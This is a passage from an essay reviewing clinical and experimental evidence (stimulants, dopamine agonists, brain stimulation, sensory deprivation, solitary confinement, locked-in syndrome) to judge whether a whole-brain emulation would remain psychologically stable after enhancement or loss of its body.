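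*Methylphenidate and the risk of psychosis in adolescents and young adults* (Hollis, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design and found no increase in psychosis in the 12 weeks after young Swedes started the drug. But Bach and colleagues also cite a study of 12,856 young people that found 1.86 times the odds of admission for psychosis or mania in the 60 days after starting a stimulant. That study included people without an ADHD diagnosis, and Salazar de Pablo and colleagues suggest that stimulants may be riskier for them. If so, the danger would be greatest for people who take the drugs as an enhancement rather than a treatment.

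Few of these studies cover the years over which a psychotic disorder can develop. Healy, O'Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Methylphenidate Treatment and Risk of Psychotic Disorder*, followed 3,956 Finns diagnosed with ADHD before age 18, for more than eight years on average. They used differences between hospital districts in how readily doctors prescribe methylphenidate, because where a child lives affects treatment but should have little other effect on the risk of psychosis. They found no overall link, but their estimates were very imprecise. For four years of daily treatment, the confidence interval ran from a risk 49 percentage points lower to one 11 points higher, although fewer than 6% of the group developed a psychotic disorder.

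Stimulant psychosis is usually temporary. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues cite data from American regulators in which symptoms disappeared in about 90% of cases once the patient stopped the drug, without the need for antipsychotics. In the remaining cases, the episode may be the start of a lasting illness.

Drugs taken to improve thinking have small benefits for healthy people. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* describes an experiment in which a range of doses had no effect on any mental ability tested, although the volunteers felt better. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis that found some gain in memory but none in attention or planning, and *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that such drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep. An upload's operators should therefore test its performance after a similar change,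 because its report of feeling better would not be evidence of improved thinking.

### Dopamine drugs and self-control

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die, and patients become slow and stiff. Dopamine agonists are drugs that act on dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine. They help patients move, but some start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviors impulse control disorders.

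Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, asked 470 patients in Luxembourg about impulse control problems. Of the 253 who took an agonist, 15.4% reported at least a slight problem, compared with 6.9% of the other 217. Among 156 patients followed for two years, the problems became more common in those taking agonists.

Other researchers report very different rates, ranging from 3.5% to 58.3% of patients according to *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. The rates differ partly because some teams include milder behaviour, such as spending too long on a hobby. A Spanish comparison, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without the disease. The risk rose with the dose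 of agonist. The affected patients were also more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, so the drugs may have brought out an existing vulnerability.

Dopamine agonists can evidently loosen self-control even in people who don't have Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's damages the brain, which might by itself explain the loss of control in patients who take the drugs for that disease. But doctors also prescribe them for prolactinomas, benign tumours of the pituitary gland, and *Treatment of Prolactinoma* gives rates of 8–25% for impulse control disorders in those patients. In one comparison, 8% of the treated patients were hypersexual and none of the controls were.

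A modest change in the strength of a person's urges could have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a man's urges to gamble vary in strength along a bell curve, and he gives in only to those more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 6 in 1,000. If a drug makes every urge stronger by half a standard deviation, he will give in to about 23 in 1,000, nearly four times as many, although most of his days will feel much the same.

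Patients usually improve when doctors reduce the dose, according to *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*. In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking dopamine agonists than among those still taking them. But some patients develop a withdrawal syndrome when they stop, according to *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists*. Patients who stop may also lose some of the movement that the drug restored.

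Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, found a lower risk of impulse control disorders among Hong Kong patients on bromocriptine than among those on pramipexole or ropinirole. Pramipexole and ropinirole act strongly on a dopamine receptor called D3, which is most common in parts of the brain that deal with reward.

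An upload's operators could make the same sort of change by altering how strongly its simulated neurons respond to dopamine, perhaps to keep it motivated through long, dull work. Judging by the Parkinson's patients, an upload altered this way might reason well and still be unable to stop doing something it knew was harmful. Intelligence tests would not reveal the problem, and the upload might not complain, since it would be doing what it wanted.

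### When an electrode changes mood

Some Parkinson's patients receive deep brain stimulation. A surgeon places a lead with several metal contacts in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps control movement, and a clinician then chooses which contacts to use and the strength and frequency of the pulses. The upper part of the nucleus is mainly involved in movement, and the part linked to emotion is only a few millimetres away, towards the bottom and inner side.

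If the current from deep brain stimulation reaches the emotional part of the subthalamic nucleus, a patient can soon become manic. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, describes patients who became euphoric, slept little, talked fast and had grand ideas about themselves. Some gambled or drove dangerously, and some had delusions and heard voices. In the studies it covers, people with earlier psychiatric problems seemed more vulnerable.

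Clinicians can sometimes trace the change to a single electrode contact. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 22 patients who became unusually cheerful while clinicians were first adjusting their stimulators. For each patient, the researchers identified the contact that produced the euphoria and compared its position with recordings made during surgery. A slow rhythm in the nucleus was strongest about two millimetres below that contact on average, and the two depths had a correlation of 0.68. Surgeons might therefore be able to use such recordings to predict which contacts will affect a patient's mood. The study included only patients who had this reaction, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is.

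Different pulses in the same area can also affect different parts of a manic state. The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describe experiments from Valerie Voon's laboratory in which ten pulses a second made patients respond more positively to emotional material. High-frequency stimulation of the lower electrode contacts made them take more risks.

Clinicians can often treat stimulation-induced mania simply by reducing the strength or frequency of the pulses, or by switching to a contact higher up, away from the emotional area. The systematic review found that this can bring the patient's mood back to normal. Doctors add a mood-stabilising drug when the mania outlasts the stimulation, or when the contact that causes it is also the one that best relieves the stiffness.

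Brain stimulation can stabilize mood as well as disturb it. *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes*, published in 2025, describes a patient with bipolar disorder that had not responded to other treatments. With an implant in the lateral habenula, a small brain region that responds to disappointment, the patient became less irritable and had fewer manic episodes. Bipolar symptoms come and go on their own, so one patient's improvement is weak evidence that the treatment works. The paper also describes a trial at a different site in which four of five patients had brief periods of hypomania, a milder form of mania, which ended after doctors adjusted the stimulation and the patients' drugs.

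These cases are relevant to any plan to boost one region of an upload. A few millimetres in the electrode's position determined whether a patient moved more easily or became manic, even though the electrode added no neurons and the rest of the brain was unchanged. Operators could place a change in an emulation far more precisely than a surgeon can, and switch it off at once. But someone would have to notice that it should be switched off, and a newly euphoric upload might insist that it felt better than ever.

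### Helping one skill and hurting another

Researchers have also tried to improve the abilities of healthy volunteers with transcranial direct current stimulation, in which a weak current passes between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes neurons under one electrode easier to excite and those under the other harder to excite.

In *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (2010), Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues taught volunteers invented symbols that stood for numbers. During each session of the six-day training, they stimulated the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, with an electric current. Volunteers learned better when the current ran in one direction and worse when it ran in the other. The improvement was still there six months later, according to *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical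 Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, but it was in using the trained symbols rather than in intelligence.

In 2013 Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh compared two brain areas and measured two skills: learning what the new symbols meant, and automaticity, which is knowing a symbol's value without trying, as most adults know that 8 is more than 3. In a common test of automaticity, people say which of two symbols is printed larger. People who know the digits well answer more slowly when a small 8 appears next to a large 3, because they can't help noticing that 8 is the bigger number.

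*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* reports that stimulating one area helped the volunteers learn the symbols but made their knowledge less automatic, while stimulating the other area had the opposite effect. The evolutionary argument predicts this kind of trade-off, and here it appeared in healthy people. However, the experiment was very small. *Can transcranial electrical stimulation improve learning difficulties in atypical brain development?* lists a study with this design that had 19 participants and three conditions, or about six people in each if they were divided evenly. One unusual volunteer could noticeably change the average of a group that size.

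Losing automaticity, the ability to use a practised skill without thinking about it, could exhaust a mind if the loss affected many skills at once, even though it isn't a mental disorder. Experienced drivers can hold a conversation because they no longer have to think about the pedals. An upload that learned skills quickly but had to concentrate to use any of them might be worse off than its original, yet the enhancement would look like a success if researchers tested only learning speed.

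### Mice with better memories

The clearest memory enhancement in animals comes from a change to the NMDA receptor, a molecule that helps the brain link events that happen together. According to *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, the receptor opens only when the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate while the receiving neuron is already active enough to push out a magnesium ion that blocks the channel. Calcium then flows in and starts the changes that strengthen the connection between the two neurons.

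One part of the receptor, called NR2B, keeps the channel open for longer, which lets the receptor link events further apart in time. Young animals have more NR2B than adults. In 1999 Tang and colleagues reversed this decline in mice by giving them extra NR2B throughout the forebrain, and the mice outperformed ordinary mice on several tests of learning and memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues later improved memory in rats in the same way (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

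Bostrom and colleagues mention that these mice became more sensitive to pain, but the difference appeared only after an injury. *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* notes that the enhanced mice behaved just like ordinary ones in tests of brief pain. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes how researchers injected irritants that cause inflammation. The enhanced mice then reacted more strongly than ordinary mice in the last phase of one test, and in another they were more sensitive to touch one and three days after the injection.

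Lasting pain resembles learning in some ways, which may be why the same change affected both. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports that the amount of NR2B in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain feels, rises when ordinary mice have long-lasting inflammation. The enhanced mice already had extra NR2B there before anything hurt them.

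Researchers can partly counteract the harm. Drugs that block NR2B reduce the pain that follows inflammation, even when injected only into the anterior cingulate cortex. Treating the whole brain might undo the memory improvement, since blocking NMDA receptors makes ordinary animals worse at learning their way around. A local injection might preserve it. In an emulation, an engineer could do the equivalent by making the memory-enhancing change everywhere except in the regions that process pain.

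An upload's operators might well try turning up the rate of learning in every synapse, and they could easily repeat the mistake of testing only for brief pain. The enhanced upload might seem as calm as its original while life went smoothly. If the change had also strengthened the lasting effects of bad experiences, the operators would find out only after a loss or a fright. Tests of stability would need to include some distress, and the operators would learn more from the upload's recovery than from its first reaction.

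### Schooling and memory prostheses

Schooling is the most widely used way to raise people's scores on intelligence tests. When a government raises the school-leaving age, pupils born just after the cutoff date have to stay longer than those born just before it, although the two groups are otherwise alike. Comparisons of such groups suggest that an extra year of school adds between one and five IQ points. Psychologists disagree about whether the gain is in general intelligence or in the particular skills the tests use.

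Studies of the same reforms disagree about their effect on mental health. Some found that longer schooling improves it, while others found no effect, or slightly more depression among pupils who had to stay. More schooling clearly doesn't make large numbers of people mentally ill, but the much lower rates of disorder among Norwegian graduates may be due in large part to who goes to university. An extra year of school also gives pupils different friends and a better chance of a good job, so even these natural experiments don't isolate the effect of becoming more able.

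Memory prostheses are a newer and more direct form of enhancement. Researchers have tested them in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. A computer records the activity that accompanies successful remembering and then stimulates the hippocampus in a similar pattern. Volunteers have done better on short memory tasks with this stimulation.

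The volunteers used these devices in hospital for hours or days, so the trials provide little evidence about psychological stability. They were also small. If 20 people try a prosthesis and none becomes ill, the true risk could still be as high as 14%. Moran and colleagues estimated the risk of psychosis on prescribed stimulants at about 1 in 660. At that rate, researchers would need nearly 2,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

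### Why some changes do more harm than others

The harm a change does seems to depend more on what it alters and how quickly than on how much ability it adds. No treatment makes a whole brain run faster, so none of these cases tests the simplest way to enhance an upload, which is to speed it up. The other enhancements have rough equivalents among these cases.

| Change to a living brain | What it alters | Can people undo the harm? | Closest enhancement of an upload |
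|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants and dopamine agonists | One chemical signal in many regions | Usually, by stopping or reducing the drug | Redesign of how neurons respond to a chemical |
| Deep brain stimulation | Activity near one contact | Usually, by changing the settings | A boost to one region |
| Stimulation through the scalp | Excitability of a region during training | Unclear, since effects on learning can last for months | Faster learning of one skill |
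| Extra NR2B in mice | The learning rule in forebrain synapses | Partly, with drugs that block NR2B | A general increase in the rate of learning |
| Schooling | Connections, through ordinary learning | Little clear harm to undo | More subjective time to study |
| Memory prosthesis | Activity in the hippocampus | Little known | Added hardware for memory |

Dopamine helps control movement, attention and reward, so a drug that strengthens its effect in one of these systems tends to strengthen it in the others. The mice had a similar problem because memory and lasting pain rely on the same receptor. An electrode changes activity in a much smaller area than a drug does. Its effects depend on which circuits the current reaches, so moving the electrode a short distance can make a patient well again.

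Learning algebra changes a great many of a student's synapses, but each changes a little at a time, under the brain's own rules, while the rest of the brain keeps working and adjusts. If the student becomes exhausted or anxious, they can stop. An engineer who rewires an upload in an afternoon gives it no chance to adjust along the way. The closest thing to schooling for an upload would be to run it faster and let it study, without editing its network.

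Schooling is also slow and produces modest gains. A commenter on the forum post *We have to Upgrade* argues that large gains are hard in adult brains because much of the variation in human ability arises during early development. If so, making an upload vastly more capable would require the riskier kinds of changes, and much larger ones than any doctor has tried. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues advise raising the dose of a stimulant slowly and watching for psychosis. Operators could likewise change an upload slowly and watch for psychosis.

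Undoing a change may also be harder than making it. Some patients have withdrawal symptoms when they stop taking dopamine agonists, which shows that a brain can adapt to a change and then react badly when the change is removed. Operators could avoid this by restoring a copy of the upload saved before the enhancement. That would remove the adaptation too, but the restored upload would not remember anything that had happened since the copy was saved.

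## Isolation, paralysis and the loss of a body

An upload might break down even if nobody altered its network, because uploading takes away the body and surroundings that its brain has always had. The economist Eli Dourado argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that this loss would almost certainly drive it insane.

### Too many unknown needs

Dourado was replying to his former teacher Robin Hanson, an economist who expects emulations to become a cheap workforce. Dourado thinks people still have Paleolithic minds and bodies, and already suffer from eating grain and sweets and sitting indoors all day. He thinks this mismatch contributes to mental illness. Giving up the body would be a much bigger change than moving from the savannah to an office. Engineers could imitate the signals a brain gets from sunlight, exercise and a good diet, but for each factor they controlled, there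 might be thousands they had never considered.

Dourado's argument depends on how many of the overlooked factors are essential to sanity. Suppose engineers overlook 1,000 factors, and each independently has a 0.3% chance of being essential. The chance that at least one is essential is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%, and Dourado is probably right. If each has only a 0.01% chance, the figure drops to about 10%. Dourado gives reasons to think that engineers would overlook many factors, but no evidence about how often a missing one does serious harm.

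The factors also overlap, because birdsong, a good meal and a friend's hand on the shoulder all affect a brain almost entirely through its nerves and blood supply. If engineers reproduced those signals accurately where they enter the brain, they would not have to think of everything in the world that might influence the signals.

In an online discussion of a proposal for uploading, one participant said that an upload would need the illusion of a body and of an interesting environment to stay sane, or even to communicate. Another replied that some injured people can't move or feel most of their bodies, and that they are unhappy about it but still sane and able to communicate. The first partly accepted this, but pointed out that few people also lose nearly all their senses, and that nobody is sure what life is like for those who do.

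### Students in a monotonous room

In 1951, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to lie on a soft bed in a sound-damped cubicle. The students wore translucent goggles, which let in light but no patterns, and cardboard gauntlets over their hands and forearms. Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first report, on 22 male students, in 1954.

*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) lists the effects as impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions, disturbed vision, hallucinations and altered brain waves. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one student hallucinated enormous dentures drifting downriver on a raft, and two felt that a second body was lying beside them. Some students lasted six days, while others gave up after one. The hallucinations stopped as soon as they left the cubicle, but headaches, clumsy handwriting and trouble studying could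 last another 24 hours.

Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that the students had behaved partly as they thought the experimenters expected. Researchers in this field often screened volunteers for psychiatric problems, asked them to sign alarming release forms and gave them a panic button. Orne and Scheibe tested the effect of these cues alone by keeping them and removing the deprivation.

They recruited 20 male students and put each one alone in a room for four hours. The room was well lit, with comfortable chairs, a sandwich, iced water and an optional task of adding numbers. The students could walk about and hear voices, cars and birds. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history and left a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" in view. These students signed a release form and had a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met an experimenter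 in ordinary clothes, who told them they were a control group.

Before and after the four hours, the students took tests of memory, perception and coordination that had shown effects of deprivation in earlier studies. The two groups differed significantly on several of the tests and in how disturbed they appeared, although both had spent those hours in the same comfortable room.

Expectation can therefore produce many of the symptoms, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the McGill result expectation explains. Orne and Scheibe stated that they weren't testing any theory of sensory deprivation, and their four-hour session, with a sandwich provided, was much easier to bear than six days in goggles. Their result is still a warning for anyone who starts the first upload, because an upload that had read Dourado's essay, and whose operators had warned it about psychosis, would be in much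 the same position as the students who saw the emergency tray.

Many psychologists had come to consider mild sensory deprivation beneficial by 1991, when Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill re-examined its effects in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*. People now pay to float in dark, quiet tanks, usually for about an hour. They choose to be there and know when the session will end, so their experience is a poor guide to the effects of months of deprivation.

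*The Effect of Visual Stimulation on Hallucinations and Other Mental Experiences* (1960) reports that random visual stimulation did not prevent mental disturbances in volunteers undergoing sensory deprivation, and suggests that a brain needs "continuous meaningful contact with the outside world". If so, engineers could not protect an upload just by giving it random visual input.

The people running an upload would have little time to correct a mistake. At a thousand times brain speed, an upload would live through six days, the longest any of the McGill students lasted, in less than nine minutes of clock time. A technician who started it before connecting its senses and went to fetch a colleague might return to a mind that had already been hallucinating for days. The upload's deprivation would also be more severe, since the students could still taste their meals and feel the bed.

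### Hallucinations after losing a sense

Doctors had seen similar symptoms long before anyone ran such experiments. Doane's 1955 thesis from the McGill group, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, collected cases of people who hallucinated after losing part of their sensory input. In 1863 a doctor called Sichel described at least seven patients who became delirious between the second and fourth nights after cataract surgery, while their eyes were bandaged. All were over sixty, and all recovered. Another doctor saw delirium in a patient who had only been kept in a dark room before an operation.

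These patients can't have picked up their symptoms from reports of sensory deprivation research, because that research hadn't begun. But they were old, frightened and in hospital, all of which can contribute to delirium. Better evidence comes from people who lose their sight gradually and live at home. Some see patterns, faces or small figures, a condition now called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Most of them realise that the images aren't real, which shows that a person can hallucinate without losing their judgement.

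Losing a limb has a similar effect. Doane cites a review of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients had a phantom limb, meaning that they still felt the missing arm or leg. Some could feel a ring on a missing finger. Estimates of how many phantoms are painful varied widely, and one was as high as 75%.

Doane's explanation is that normal perception depends on a constant supply of varied input. When a region of the brain loses that input, its neurons may become so sensitive that stray signals set off a sensation. Signals from other parts of the body may also take over the region. An accurate emulation would reproduce both processes, so an upload without a body would probably feel that it had one. The upload might find this comforting, or it might feel pain it could not relieve, such as a cramp in a missing leg.

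The phantoms may also depend on having once had a working body. Doane describes a small study of 24 child amputees in which none of those who lost a limb before age six developed a phantom. An adult's upload would have decades of experience of its body, so it could not count on avoiding phantoms in the same way.

### Prisoners and space crews

Laboratory volunteers can leave, and their isolation usually lasts days at most. Prisoners in solitary confinement often spend 22 hours or more a day alone in a cell for months or years. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 such prisoners in Massachusetts who had trouble thinking and remembering, distorted perceptions, panic and violent impulses. Their symptoms subsided quickly when the isolation ended. But they were taking part in a lawsuit over their conditions, so they were not typical and had a reason to stress the harm.

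Maureen O'Keefe of the Colorado Department of Corrections and her colleagues tried to do better by following about 250 male prisoners for a year, giving them questionnaires about their symptoms every few months. Some of the men were in long-term segregation, and others were in ordinary prisons or a prison for people with mental illness. The researchers expected the segregated men to deteriorate. These men began with many symptoms, but on average they improved a little at first and then changed little, much like the men who were not in segregation.

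Grassian and other critics, including the psychologist Craig Haney, say that the study could not have detected the harm. Many men in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation, which weakened the comparison. The study relied heavily on what prisoners were willing to tell a researcher, and the critics argue that prison records showed psychiatric crises that the questionnaires missed. Averages can hide such crises too. If nine men each improve by one point and a tenth worsens by nine, the average stays the same.

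In New York City's jails, however, prisoners who had been in solitary were nearly seven times as likely to injure themselves as other prisoners, after researchers adjusted for serious mental illness and length of stay. Some may have hurt themselves to get out of solitary, so an injury was not necessarily a sign of mental disorder. Long isolation seems to be dangerous for some people, particularly those who are already ill, but many endure it without becoming psychotic.

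In the Mars-500 experiment, six healthy men were confined together for 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, from 2010 to 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked their sleep, mood and alertness. One man reported symptoms of depression in almost every week of the mission, and one had lasting insomnia that made him less alert. Two men showed no disturbance or distress. None of the crew left early, but they were volunteers who had passed careful screening and knew when the mission would end.

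### Living with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, are awake and able to think but almost completely paralysed. In the classic form they can only blink and move their eyes up and down, and they use these movements as a code to communicate. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked members of a French patients' association how happy they were.

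Patients can give the same answer on a happiness scale but mean different things, because each judges their life by what they have come to expect. Bruno and colleagues therefore defined the ends of the scale by each patient's own memories. +5 meant as good as the best period of their life before the illness, and −5 meant as bad as the worst period they had ever had. The researchers counted scores of 0 and above as happy.

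Of the 168 people invited, 91 replied (54%), and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. Forty-seven of these (72%) were happy, with a median score of +3, and the other 18 were unhappy, with a median of −4. The unhappy patients were more likely to be anxious, to have been locked in for less time and to have recovered no speech.

Because of missing answers, the share of invited patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone whose answers are missing was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. The true figure is probably below 72%, since the people who skipped the questions on quality of life had more pain than those who answered. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have discouraged complaints. Many of those analysed were no longer completely locked in, as 55% had regained some speech and 70% could move a limb a little.

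Only half of the patients who were happy on this scale wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7%) said they wanted it.

Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted by giving up goals they could no longer reach, but the unhappiest patients may also have died sooner. Following the same people over time can help separate these explanations, and Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, which summarises the results, reports that nearly 75% of the 39 patients had a stable or better quality of life at the end. The severity of their disability at the start was not correlated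 with their quality of life six years later. But this study, too, could only include people who had survived.

*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that relatives and carers tend to underestimate how well these patients are doing. Healthy people who imagine life as an upload might make the same mistake.

Studies of spinal cord injury also find adaptation, though it is incomplete. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 recently paralysed people to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. Their average was 2.96, compared with 3.82 for people who had not been injured. About one person in five has depression after such an injury, a higher rate than in the general population.

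Bruno and colleagues think a locked-in patient can take up to a year to reach a steady level of wellbeing. An upload running at a thousand times brain speed would experience a year in about nine hours. Operators who saw it in despair on the first afternoon might find it much calmer the next morning, although it would have lived through a terrible year in between.

### What a paralysed person still has

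Evidence from paralysed patients gives the reply to Dourado some support. Most people who lose nearly all movement don't go insane, and many are happy. But these patients keep much that an upload with no body would lose.

| Group | Sight, hearing and touch | Movement | Hormones and signals from the organs | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill students | Monotonous | Restricted | Kept | Almost none |
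| Prisoners in solitary | Kept, in a bare cell | Restricted | Kept | Very little |
| Mars-500 crew | Kept | Kept, in a small space | Kept | Five crewmates |
| Locked-in patients | Mostly kept | Almost none | Kept | Often family and carers |
| People paralysed from the neck down | Touch mostly lost | Head and face | Mostly kept | Often family and carers |
| Upload with no simulated body or world | None | None | None | None |

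Locked-in patients can hear and breathe (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, *Locked-in syndrome*, 2024), and many can feel their bodies even though they can't move them. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients reported pain, which means that signals from the body still reach the brain. Of the people Bruno and colleagues analysed, nearly two thirds lived at home and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships.

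Even a broken neck leaves important connections between the body and brain in place. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood. The brain uses both to track hunger, illness and danger, and many researchers think they contribute to emotion. A racing heart, for example, can make a worried person more anxious.

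Some of these signals also end a reaction once it has begun. Under stress, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, sets off a chain of hormones that makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. When cortisol reaches the brain, it suppresses this chain. An upload without simulated adrenal glands would have no cortisol to do this, so its hypothalamus might keep responding after the stress has ended.

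An accurate emulation would still get tired, because the need for sleep builds up within the brain. But the brain's internal clock relies on daylight reaching the eyes to stay in step with the day. In many people who are completely blind, the clock drifts in and out of step, and they sleep badly when it doesn't match the day. An upload with no eyes would have the same problem unless its operators simulated the daily signal from light.

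No group in the table has lost everything. Patients with total locked-in syndrome come closest, but they can't move even their eyes, so they can't answer a questionnaire. Dourado's prediction therefore remains plausible for an upload with no input at all, but it is much less plausible for one with working senses, some way to act and people to talk to.

### How detailed a simulated body would have to be

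Few people who plan for uploading intend to leave out the body. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an upload would need one, because the brain regions that control movement and handle the senses are too closely connected to those used for planning and judgement to be separated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes the related point that neural circuits evolved to control bodies that had to hunt, flee and survive. The remaining question is how closely the simulated body must match the original.

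Zanichelli and colleagues set out both sides of this debate. One side holds that an upload needs a detailed copy of its own body. People and animals deprived of sensation or movement develop problems, so a brain needs some interaction with a body to keep working. A person's skills also fit their own limbs, so a violinist's upload might be unable to play with arms of a different length. Hormones and other chemicals constantly affect mood and drives, so an upload with generic body chemistry might have a different temperament from its original.

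The other side holds that long-term memories and personality are in the brain, and that the body mostly causes passing changes in mood. People remain themselves after losing limbs or receiving artificial joints, new organs or cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve. The brain also has orderly maps of the body and the senses, so engineers would know roughly where to connect a new body and new senses. On this view, a simple body that let the upload sense and act would be enough if the emulated brain could adapt to it.

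Much of this debate is about whether the upload would be the same person rather than whether it would be stable. For stability, copying the exact length of the violinist's arms seems unimportant, because people adapt to injury, ageing and growth. Copying the body's chemistry matters more. Successful kidney transplants are good evidence that a person's original kidneys aren't essential, but no evidence that a brain can do without a kidney's effects on the blood. A generic body with working hormones and organs would probably be enough, but a perfect visual copy of the original body with nothing inside it might not be.

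The brain adjusts quickly to unfamiliar bodies. Linssen and Lemmens describe how people who steer a robot while watching through its camera soon feel as if they are where the robot is. If the robot hangs over a cliff, they sweat as if they were in danger themselves. But a delay, or a mismatch between what a person sees and what they feel, can destroy the illusion. People may also find it harder to adapt to a body with a very different shape, because the human nervous system has circuits for walking but none for slithering or flying.

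*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if a mind depends on its body and surroundings, a simulation of it must also include them, together with the timing and feedback that connect them. An upload running at a thousand times brain speed could not use an ordinary robot as its body, because the robot's arm would seem to take many minutes to lift a cup. The upload would need a simulated body that ran as fast as it did.

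### Too fast for company

A simulated body would not keep a fast upload in touch with its family. If the upload ran at a thousand times brain speed and its daughter called for an hour every Sunday, each call would last six subjective weeks, and the upload would then wait 19 subjective years for the next one. Even at ten times brain speed, the wait would be about ten weeks.

To imitate the distance to Mars, the Mars-500 organisers delayed messages between the crew and mission control by up to about 12 minutes each way, so a reply could take 24 minutes even if mission control answered at once. An upload running at a thousand times brain speed would experience about the same wait when someone took a second and a half to answer. The crew reported far more conflicts with mission control than with one another, though the delay was only one possible cause. Crew members could also talk to each other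 at normal speed, and an upload would likewise need companions running at its own speed.

Friends of locked-in patients face a delay more like the upload's. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking his left eye, at an average of about two minutes per word, roughly 300 times slower than ordinary speech. Those who cared about him were willing to wait, which suggests that affection can last despite very slow conversation. But they waited for a few hours at a time and then went home to people who talked normally.

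Other uploads running at the same speed could give the upload that ordinary company and protect it from the kind of isolation prisoners experience in solitary confinement. They would not replace its daughter, who would age only one year while the upload lived a thousand years without her.

The upload could also slow down to be with her. Suppose it works an eight-hour day at a thousand times brain speed, which takes 29 seconds of clock time, and then spends the other 16 hours of its day at normal speed with its family. It would live 24 subjective hours in slightly more than 16 clock hours, which is only one and a half times as fast as its family. An employer who wanted the full advantage of speed would have a reason to cut the family time, and the upload would suffer for it.

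### Fear of death in an upload

Linssen and Lemmens argue that an upload would still have plenty to fear, even without an ageing body and with the ability to keep backups. Its existence would depend on hardware that someone else might control, and anyone with access could erase or alter it. A backup would help, but an upload restored from a month-old copy would have lost a month of its life.

Making the hardware safer might not cure the fear either. Linssen and Lemmens quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who wrote that for someone who could live 900 years, a fatal accident would be "10 times more absurd". Safer hardware likewise gives an upload more to lose. If its chance of permanent deletion is *q* every year, it will live another 1/*q* years on average. That is a thousand years at a risk of one in a thousand, and a million years at one in a million. Its expected loss in any one year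 is *q* × 1/*q*, which is always one year of life. Better hardware would therefore reassure an upload that thought mostly about how likely death was, but not one that thought about how much it had to lose.

Linssen and Lemmens also trace part of people's fear of death to the limits of the body, which constantly remind them that they are not in control. An upload could choose and redesign its body, but every body restricts what its owner can sense and do. If a better body was too expensive or too hard to use, the upload might feel trapped in the one it had. It would face that body's limits every day, whereas hardware failure might seem remote.

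Their evidence that such fears would carry over is mostly indirect. In one virtual reality study they describe, researchers told volunteers that a university would store digital versions of them for future generations. When the volunteers learned this was untrue, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. People can evidently care a great deal about a digital legacy, although some of the anger may have been about the deception.

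None of this implies that an upload would be less stable than its original. Most people cope with knowing they will die well enough to work, sleep and raise children. An upload would inherit the same ways of coping and would have fewer daily reminders of death, since its friends would not grow old and its joints would not ache. Linssen and Lemmens also note that without any possibility of ending, uploads "would be trapped". An upload in severe and lasting distress might find that more frightening than death.

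## What simulated nervous systems show about stability

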